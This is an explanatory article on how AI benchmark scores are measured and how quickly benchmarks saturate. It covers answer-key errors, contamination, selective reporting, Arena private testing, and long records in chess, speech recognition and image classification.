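# How fast AI improves on benchmarks and what composite capability indices show

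## What a benchmark score measures and when a benchmark stops being useful

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, contest problems in mathematics, or bugs in real software that the system has to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the system gets right. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), designers often want the tasks to represent real-world use.

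Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Because a benchmark's tasks stay the same, a score from 2026 can be compared with one from 2023, and much of what people believe about the pace of AI progress is based on such comparisons. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score anyone has reported up to a given date. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest overall capability at the time of its release, so a specialised system can hold the record on one benchmark without being a frontier model.

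### The life of one benchmark

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the test known as MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams and undergraduate course questions. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 14,079 of them make up the test itself.

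Each question has four options, so a system that picks at random scores about 25%. This is the floor, the lowest score that carries any information about ability. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, found models scoring below chance on a science test because they got no points for answers that weren't in the required format, so their scores mostly measured formatting.

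OpenAI's GPT-3, the frontier model of 2020, came in four sizes. On MMLU, the versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, while the largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. The three smaller versions scored about the same, despite a nearly fivefold range in size, because MMLU was too hard to show the differences between them. Hendrycks and colleagues show the GPT-3 models improving more steadily with size on two easier tests. The highest MMLU score at the benchmark's publication was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a model smaller than the largest GPT-3 but trained specifically to answer questions.

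Four years later, scores were close to the maximum. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, a web page by the commentator Alan D. Thompson, lists a score of 92.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. It was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

A benchmark can stop being useful before models reach 100%, because some of its answer keys are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the full test contain errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Some questions have the wrong option marked as correct, some have two right options or none, and some refer to missing material, such as an "equation 16" that appears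 nowhere. A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the flawed ones would score about 95%, which is roughly MMLU's ceiling, the highest score a model can reach given the errors in the test.

A model can score above this ceiling, though, if it has memorised the incorrect answers in the key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, which they take as possible evidence of memorisation.

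Wrong answer keys also change how models rank. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the sampled virology questions and ranked 16th, but on the error-free questions alone it scored 93% and tied for first. Some of the remaining misses are the models' own mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that frontier models still failed some elementary word problems. Errors in the original tests had hidden those failures.

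### The band where a score is informative

Models of different ability can all score 0% on a hard enough test or 100% on an easy enough one. In either case, as Epoch AI points out, the benchmark gives no signal about which model is better. A benchmark is useful for comparing models only while their scores fall between these extremes, and this period is short because models improve quickly.

A benchmark distinguishes models poorly when their scores are near the bottom or top of its scale, as Epoch AI's score table shows. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of a demanding American school mathematics contest, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1% and Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from July 2024, scored 3%. Both models failed almost every problem, so the difference is not good evidence that the smaller one is better at mathematics. On GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school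 word problems, GPT-4 was clearly ahead, with 92% to the smaller model's 82%. But GSM8K barely separates models near the top of its scale, where the later GPT-4o mini scored 91%, one point below GPT-4.

Models can move through the middle of a benchmark's score range quickly. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4o scored 6% in August 2024, o1-preview 31% in September, its successor o1 73% in December, and GPT-5 91% in August 2025. The test had been nearly useless for comparing leading models, became very informative for about a year, and then left little room for higher scores.

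Some of that speed comes from the percentage scale. If scores follow a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again towards a limit, the same improvement that lifts one model from 50% to 60% lifts another from 95% to only 96.6%. Converting the scores to log-odds makes the two gains equal.

The width of the informative band depends on the mix of questions. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard separates models finely over a narrow range of capability, while one whose questions vary from easy to very hard covers a wider range but has few questions at any one level. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a question's power to separate models as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of frontier models, and φ is a function with a single peak at zero, where difficulty matches capability. The variable z, between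 0 and 1, measures how predictable the question has become, for instance because it has leaked into training data.

As c rises, the easy questions stop helping to distinguish between models. If all the leading models solve the same 400 questions of a 500-question test, only the other 100 can separate them. The single peak is an assumption of their model, not something they measured, but it is hard to see how a question that every model answers correctly could help to rank them.

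### What else goes into a score

A benchmark score depends on how the test was run as well as on the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) identifies at least five factors that jointly produce a score, including the software around the model and the effort spent on drawing out its abilities. Public rankings usually give only the model and its score.

The software around a model matters most on tasks that take many steps. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model has to find and fix each bug, and automatic tests then check the fix. It works through a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and code around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a fairly simple scaffold in which the model repeatedly takes an action and sees the result, using a command line and file-editing tools, with a limit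 on how much text it may process. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the limits, then reran key models, and scores rose significantly. A trend line that combined the old and new scores would show a jump caused by the upgrade rather than by more capable models.

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or close variants of them. Angulo and colleagues compare it to an exam on which two students both get 92%, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key, so the examiner can't tell from the marks which student did the work.

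SWE-bench Verified had both this problem and faulty scoring. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic tests rejected correct repairs, for example for not using a function name that the task description never mentions.

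That makes about 82 bad tasks in a set of 500. If models could solve none of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, well below the 90–95% implied by Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail it had learned from the software's release notes. OpenAI then tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark; the best score at the time was 80.9%.

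### Three ways to date the end

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that researchers have not agreed on when a benchmark stops being useful. Some say it happens when models reach human level, some when scores hit a fixed ceiling, and others when nobody can tell the best models apart any more.

Human performance is the oldest yardstick and the easiest to explain. A chart in *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on collecting test questions with people and models in the loop, sets the first score on each benchmark at minus one and human performance at zero, so a test counts as beaten when its line crosses zero. The human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks, depends on which people take the test. MMLU had two baselines: 34.5% for workers without special training, hired online, and an estimated 89.8% for experts. Hendrycks and colleagues based the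 expert estimate on top candidates' marks in real exams where they had them, and on educated guesses where they did not. GPT-3 had already beaten the first baseline when the test was released, while the score that beat the second, 92.3%, dates from September 2024, four years later.

This is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks for the number of people behind a baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and the conditions of their test. But even a careful baseline doesn't show how far apart two models are, because both can be above human level and still differ greatly.

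A fixed mark, such as 80% or 90%, needs no human volunteers and gives a clear date. But it is arbitrary, because a score of 80% leaves 20 points to gain on a test without faulty questions and only four on a test where the highest honest score is 84%. Tying the mark to an estimated ceiling only helps if the estimate is good. Thompson's page puts the ceiling of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at around 80%, but also lists a score of 93.8%, well above that estimate.

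The remaining definition depends on whether the gap between the best models is larger than chance would produce. For a model with success rate s on n questions, the standard error of the score is about √(s(1 − s)/n). At the usual 95% confidence level, the threshold for a gap between two models is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A smaller gap could be luck. Because both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can often detect somewhat smaller gaps. In the six months before OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. With 500 tasks, the threshold is about 5.1 points, so the 6-point gain only slightly exceeded it.

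Akhtar and colleagues adopt this definition, with a more cautious allowance for noise, and build a saturation index on it. They call a benchmark saturated only if the leading scores are also close to its ceiling. If the scores bunch together lower down, they call it stagnation, which may be temporary. On OTIS Mock AIME, for example, several leading models of mid-2024 scored between 6% and 10%, but the test separated models very well once reasoning models arrived.

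An invented example shows how far the definitions can diverge. A benchmark of 1,000 questions appears in January 2023. A group of graduates scores 70% on it, and errors in the answer key cap scores at about 95%. The table compares the best model with the fifth-best, as Akhtar and colleagues do.

| Date | Best score | Fifth-best score | Gap in points | Gap needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
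| January 2023 | 35% | 25% | 10 | 4.0 |
| July 2023 | 52% | 41% | 11 | 4.3 |
| January 2024 | 71% | 58% | 13 | 4.2 |
| July 2024 | 83% | 74% | 9 | 3.6 |
| January 2025 | 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.9 |
| July 2025 | 93% | 91% | 2 | 2.4 |

This benchmark stops being useful in January 2024 if the cutoff is the human baseline, in July 2024 if it is the 80% mark, and in July 2025 if it is the point where scores no longer separate models. Its useful life is therefore 12, 18 or 30 months, all consistent with Epoch AI's statement that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

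The order can also change. If the human baseline came from specialists who score 89%, models would reach it in January 2025, after the 80% mark. If the benchmark had 200 questions instead of 1,000, the gap needed to tell models apart in January 2025 would be about 6.5 points rather than 2.9, and the benchmark would stop separating the same models six months earlier.

Separation is the most important definition for tracking progress, because a benchmark that cannot rank the best models cannot show much further improvement either. It also needs the most data, since it requires the scores of several models and the number of questions. Many older records contain only the best score of each year, so a human baseline or a fixed mark may be the only definition that can be applied to them.

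Scores on OTIS Mock AIME rose 67 points in four months in late 2024, in the stretch where an S-shaped curve is steepest. It is harder to tell whether scores rise faster than they used to. A test that stops being useful within a few years can't show a decade of progress, so the comparison has to use different benchmarks or composite indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number per model. The hardest question is whether a rising score means rising general capability. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

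## Where the records come from and which results they leave out

A trend line that covers several years needs scores from many models, and most researchers take these from public trackers rather than run all the tests themselves. The trackers differ in who ran the tests, whether every model was tested under the same conditions, and how far back the results go.

### The main trackers

Papers with Code, which CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) likens to Wikipedia, was the usual place to look up machine learning records from 2018 to 2025. The wiki linked research papers to their code and kept a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric. Coursera, citing one of the site's creators, says the site had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, though this is probably an early count.

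The scores came from papers in which researchers tested their own systems in their own ways, so neighbouring entries on a leaderboard could come from quite different setups. But the site covered many fields and its records went back as far as the papers did, which made it useful for Ott and colleagues' 2022 survey of how benchmarks saturate.

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025. Its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the old leaderboards remain only in an archive that is no longer updated. CodeSOTA presents itself as the replacement. A Hugging Face engineer who posts as nielz_r is also rebuilding the site, using AI agents to read papers and fill in the leaderboards. The engineer checks the results personally and started with prominent papers already known to hold records.

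The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual report on the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), takes its scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements, and assumes that the companies' figures are accurate. Its main chart runs from 2012 to 2025 and shows each year's best model as a percentage of human performance on the same test, which is easy to misread as a raw score. On SWE-bench Verified, the report shows performance rising from about 60% of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, but the best raw score in February 2026 was 80.9%.

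Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub, which opened in late 2024, combines tests that Epoch AI runs itself with results from other sources. Epoch AI runs its own tests with consistent, documented settings for all models. The data behind its composite index cover 264 models and 59 benchmarks from 2023 onwards. Epoch AI lists 13 of those benchmarks as its own runs, counting old and new versions of the same test separately. The other scores come from outside leaderboards and developers' reports, where conditions vary more. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models, also runs a common set of tests itself and measures price and speed.

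On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

Arena has no fixed questions and no ceiling, so it can't saturate in the way MMLU did. Its ratings go back to 2023, when OpenAI's best model was rated 1,322, according to Stanford HAI. The leader in March 2026 was rated 1,503. Under the rating formula, voters would prefer the newer model about 74% of the time. That is a modest margin for three years of progress, but it may reflect the requests people type as much as the models, because the vote depends on taste when both models can answer an easy question.

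### How designers choose tasks

All these records leave out some results, but an omission changes the apparent speed of progress only if it affects older and newer models differently. If every developer inflated every score by five points, the trend line would move up but its slope would stay the same.

Selection starts when somebody builds a benchmark. Esposito and Zhang point out that designers choose tasks with clear answers that someone can verify, rather than drawing at random from everything an expert in the field might do. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test in seconds, but judging a legal brief takes a lawyer's time.

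The records lean heavily towards mathematics and code. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. It classes ten of the 15 most popular as testing mathematics, at least in part, and another three as testing coding.

Leaving out tasks that are hard to score probably makes AI progress look faster than it is across useful work as a whole. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can check them, so skills that are easy to test also tend to be easy to train. Nobody can tell how large the effect is from the benchmarks alone, because the missing tasks have no scores.

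Designers also remove tasks that current models can already do. Adversarial NLI, a language test that Nie and colleagues published in 2020, is an extreme case. The system reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In the first round, people wrote statements to fool a version of BERT, a Google language model, and the test set includes only the statements that succeeded. That version of BERT therefore scored 0%, while guessing scores about 33%.

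Such filtering can make a benchmark show progress where there was none. In an invented example, two models each solve 600 of 1,000 questions, but not the same 600. The designers keep only the 400 questions that the first model failed, and the second model solves 150 of these. The first model now scores 0% and the second 37.5%, although they did equally well on the full set. If the second model came out a year after the first, the benchmark would show a gain of 37.5 points over that year.

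Filtering thus makes progress look faster just after a benchmark's release, especially when the first models on the chart are the ones the designers filtered against. It makes progress in earlier years look slower, because models from those years mostly score near the floor on the remaining tasks, and their improvement on the easier tasks that were removed doesn't appear.

### What developers publish

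A developer with a new model can choose from dozens of benchmarks, as Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes, and can also choose how to run them. Baack and colleagues found 231 different benchmarks in the 2025 announcements. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most frequently highlighted test, the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to present their own models.

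If developers pick the tests on which a new model gained most, progress looks faster than it would on a fixed list. Their choice of tests also leaves large gaps in the data. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on comparing models when many scores are missing, leaves out the models and tests with the fewest results. Its table of 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks still has only 5,371 scores, about a tenth of the possible total.

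Developers also drop old tests. Baack and colleagues' popularity rankings suggest this, although they cover only one year and so can't track a benchmark from release to release. MMLU was the most popular benchmark for developers' fully open-source models but ranked 35th for their closed ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. Both tests are close to saturation, which is a good reason to stop using them, but the paper warns that a developer may also leave out a score because of cost or marketing.

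Dropping a test when scores near its maximum removes the flat end of its curve. A chart that joins the remaining results then goes from one steep stretch to the next and makes progress look faster, although much of the flattening it leaves out occurs only because scores have little room left to rise. Poor quality is less likely to get a test dropped. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions of this test that Baack and colleagues found came after that estimate.

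Developers also choose the settings behind a score, including how much to spend on computing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The system did solve those puzzles, but if the previous record came from a run costing a few hundred dollars, part of the rise reflects the larger budget, and progress at a fixed cost was slower than the chart suggests.

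There is less evidence that developers misreport the scores they publish. Epoch AI compared developers' own results on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with its independent runs of frontier models released between 2023 and 2025, and most matched closely. This suggests that the published scores are reliable, but the comparison can't detect results that developers withheld.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to detect the effects of selection from the scores themselves. It estimates models' capabilities once from nine "optimized-for" benchmarks and once from ten that developers had not optimized for. If developers were training for particular tests or hiding bad results, models should look better on the first group. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of this. That counts against very large distortions, though a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss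 a modest one.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. It limits the effect by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published however well or badly a model scores.

### Private testing on Arena

The most detailed study of selective reporting, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), is about Arena. It combined several sources covering 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

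Developers could enter unreleased models under false names. They could test many variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished. To find these variants, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025. They identified 27 from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Publishing only the highest-rated of several variants inflates the rating because it selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose the variants are equally good, and luck in the votes gives each rating a standard error of s points. A developer who submits one model will on average get its true rating, but the highest of ten ratings will average about 1.5s above the true value, and the highest of 50 about 2.2s.

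The dispute is about how much picking the best of several variants matters. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1,200, but their results differ between passages. One reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20. If the ratings are normally distributed, those gains imply standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. Either way, the size of the gain depends on the spread they assumed.

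Arena made essentially this objection in its reply. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning less than 52% of contests. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes the same case, adds that variants may differ in quality, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find the best one.

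Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is well within chance, as Arena replied. Singh and colleagues then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, because the combined margin of error is about 34 points.

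Arena seems to be right that luck adds little once thousands of people have voted. But the more serious complaint remains, because a variant can win more votes by being friendlier or writing longer answers, without being more capable, and extra votes won't remove that advantage. Meta, for example, had customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard to suit human preferences, according to an Arena statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version and changed its rules.

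Developers whose models appear often also collect many of the visitors' requests, which can help them train their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. They tested the effect of such data by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

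Arena objects that the doubling doesn't carry over to its leaderboard because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. That is a fair objection about the size of the gain, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at answering Arena-style requests without a similar gain elsewhere.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. Its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, and it says that any developer can submit as many variants as its capacity allows. It promised to state this more clearly and to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It did not promise to publish the scores of variants that developers abandon. Willison had criticised an earlier reply for avoiding this point,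 since hidden scores give developers a reason to game the system.

Private testing inflates the trend over time if it became more common. A constant bonus for every leading model wouldn't change the slope, but if developers tested one variant in 2023 and 27 in 2025, ratings rose faster than the models improved. Singh and colleagues' sample of private variants covers only three months, so it can't show whether private testing became more common.

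### Which models the trackers test

Testing costs money, and readers mostly want to know about the newest and strongest models. Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier, and its composite index leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. Stanford HAI's main chart shows only the best model of each year.

A chart of records also depends on how many models are tested. If 100 equally good models take a 500-question test, each with an 80% chance on every question, the best score will on average be nearly two points higher than if ten models take it. Progress therefore looks slightly faster as developers release more models. The effect is small compared with the gains of the past few years, but it matters when the top models are only a point or two apart.

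Because these records neglect small models, they understate how quickly the cost of running a model with a given level of ability falls. If a frontier model scores 80% one year and a model small enough to run on a laptop matches it the next, a chart of the best scores doesn't show the improvement.

A benchmark from 2025 may have no scores for models from 2022, and trackers can't test those models later if their developers have withdrawn them. The record then starts with models that were already strong. If earlier progress was slower, the average pace looks too fast.

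On Arena, older models gradually stop receiving votes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from contests without an announcement, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. Arena can still compare a retired model with a new one indirectly, through other models that link them. If A usually beat B, and B usually beat C, then A should beat C. But the comparison becomes unreliable when there are few links between the old models and the new, or when visitors in 2026 ask for different things than visitors in 2023 did. The error could go in either direction, so a long rise in Arena ratings is weaker evidence about the pace of progress than a comparison of two models that met in thousands of contests in the same month.

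## Long records on older benchmarks, from chess and speech to ImageNet

Some records of AI performance start in the 1980s and 1990s, long before large language models. Researchers tested successive systems on the same task, sometimes for decades, so these records can show whether progress on it was steady or came in bursts.

### Chess

The longest record is for chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played programs against each other and rated them on the Elo scale. A rating difference means the same as on Arena, with a draw counting as half a win. At the end of 1984, the best program was rated 1,631. The association's last list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), is based on 164,540 games and has the program Lc0 in first place at 3,586.

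That is a rise of 1,955 points in 39 years, or about 50 a year. A program rated 50 points above its opponent scores about 57%, so each year's best program was usually only a little better than the previous year's. After ten years at that pace, the gap is 500 points, and the newer program should score about 95% against the older one.

The rise was fairly smooth from 1985 to 2007. Then the top rating jumped by 303 points in 2008 and did not rise in the next four years. Part of the jump came from the SSDF's switch to much faster computers that year, when the average program gained 120 points. The rest probably came from one program, Deep Rybka 3, since two other rating lists jumped at about the same time without changing their hardware. Progress resumed at about 47 points a year between 2013 and 2020, but the top rating rose only 13 points in the three years after that.

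The last slowdown is hard to interpret. Very strong programs often draw with each other, which keeps their ratings close together even if one is better at the game. Pohl (2026), who runs another rating list, no longer calls his numbers Elo, because programs so far above human strength have no realistic human rating. Differences of a few points can also be due to chance. According to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Lc0 was the first program to pass 3,600, with a rating of 3,610 after 297 games. By the end of the year, after 600 games, its rating had fallen to 3,586.

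Chess ratings also reflect both better programs and faster computers. The leading program of 1984 ran on a 4 MHz processor, and the leading program of 2020 ran on eight cores at 3.6 GHz. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess, though the estimates were very noisy. Better software clearly mattered too, since on equal hardware the best program of 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version of the same program.

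### Telephone conversations

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Texas Instruments recorded the calls in 1990 and 1991. A speech recognition system has to transcribe the calls, and its word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

In 1995 an IBM system had an error rate of about 43% on conversational telephone speech. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a fall from 14% "just a few years ago" to 8.0%, 6.6% and then 5.8%. Later in 2017 a Microsoft system reached 5.1%. The error rate fell more than eightfold in 22 years, although the 1995 figure isn't strictly comparable because it comes from different calls. Researchers cut the rate by almost two thirds, from 14% to 5.1%, within a few years, mostly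 by using neural networks.

Speech researchers had already moved to harder tests several times. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) lists the earlier tests as speech with a small vocabulary, then newspaper articles read aloud, then news broadcasts. Error rates go up whenever the field moves to a harder test, so scores from different tasks can't be joined into one curve for speech recognition.

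The human baseline rested on surprisingly little evidence for such a well-studied task. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced it to a "personal communication" with no study behind it. They therefore slipped the test recordings into the weekly work of professional transcribers, who got 5.9% of the words wrong. Microsoft's 2016 system did slightly better, with 5.8%. As Microsoft acknowledged, other researchers then had several people transcribe each call and measured a human error rate of 5.1%, lower than the 2016 system's.

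### Handwritten digits and ImageNet

MNIST, released in 1998, is a set of small images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of which are used for testing. The best system of 1998 misread 0.7% of the test images, or 70. The lowest error rate fell to 0.4% in 2003, 0.35% in 2010 and 0.23% in 2012.

The error fell by an average of 7.6% a year over those 14 years. It fell by 10.6% a year until 2003, 1.9% a year from 2003 to 2010 and 19% a year in the last two years, when researchers had begun to train much larger networks on graphics processors (GPUs). The drop in the last two years could be due to chance, because it amounts to 12 fewer misclassified images, and two systems at this level normally need to differ by about 15 to rule chance out.

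ImageNet was a much harder test, with photographs in 1,000 categories. In the yearly contest, held from 2010 to 2017, a system could name five categories for each photograph and made an error if none was right. The table takes its earlier winning error rates from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the first five years. The later results and the entry numbers, which cover all the contest's tasks, come from *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017).

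| Year | Winning error rate | Fall from the year before | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 115 |

The error rate on ImageNet fell by an average of 30% a year, about four times as fast as on MNIST. The famous drop came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a large neural network now known as AlexNet. The runner-up used older methods and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the record would not have improved in 2012.

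*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017 reprint) reports an error rate of 17.0% on the 2010 test images, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner. Because both results are on the same images, the improvement did not come simply from easier test images.

AI Impacts calculated in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* that AlexNet's result was three years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend is linear in the error rate, four years if it is linear in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is linear in the reciprocal (1 divided by the error rate). All three figures are fragile because the trend is based on only two earlier contests, which cover one year of progress.

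AlexNet's 2012 win brought the largest drop in error in percentage points, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 removed a larger share of the remaining errors. The progress is better described as a four-year burst than as a single jump. By 2013, nearly all the teams had switched to the same kind of network as AlexNet, and the number of entries had almost tripled. The extra entries alone can explain only a tiny part of such large drops in error.

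Yann LeCun had developed this type of network decades earlier. In an email that Grace quotes, he attributed the success to a very efficient program for GPUs, which let the team train a network in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying variations. So before the sudden drop, chips had been getting faster and datasets larger for years, without a visible effect on the contest's scores.

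The contest ended its classification track after 2017 because so few errors were left, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains.

### Attempts to measure progress across fields

Grace's survey, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was an early attempt to compare rates of progress in different fields. It covered Boolean satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. In many of these fields, better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. Progress was usually fairly smooth over several years but varied a lot from year to year.

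The rates are hard to compare across fields because they are measured in different units. Each year, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points, Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap), and the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits. Grace could compare the contributions of hardware and software within each field, but couldn't say which field was improving fastest.

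The survey also shows how the choice of problems affects the result. In competitions for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, performance improved by 5–15% a year. But one researcher had collected problems specifically to illustrate fast progress, and one of these took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speed-up of at least 300,000 times. Grace concluded that competitions announced in advance are better evidence than examples chosen afterwards, and that even the competitions probably overstate progress, since people work hardest on what they can measure.

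Grace lists the accuracy of programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, which rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992 but had reached only 93.2% by 2008. The numbers come from different tests, so they only roughly suggest fast early progress followed by a long plateau. Grace found the same pattern in much of machine learning, with steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, but noted that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

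Grace's survey dates from December 2013. Over the next four years, the winning ImageNet error fell from 11.7% to 2.25%, and Switchboard errors fell to about the human level. In chess, Grace saw no progress after 2008, but the top SSDF rating then rose by more than 300 points by 2020. Grace described the survey as a collection of first glances and didn't forecast that either plateau would last. Still, extending those trends would have produced badly wrong forecasts, which is a reason for caution about inferring a permanent slowdown from a few flat years.

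Thompson and Sherry (2022) later published a much broader study, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, using 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They argue that many earlier claims about the pace of progress relied on inadequate data or narrow problems. The study covers algorithms across computing, so it provides little evidence about accuracy on tasks such as recognising speech.

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (2021), Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues studied who sets the records. They linked about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers with Code to the underlying papers, and grouped collaborating researchers and institutions into communities. The communities most likely to improve a record spanned several institutions, included both universities and companies, and kept working on the same benchmark. A new record was often a turning point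 for many other researchers.

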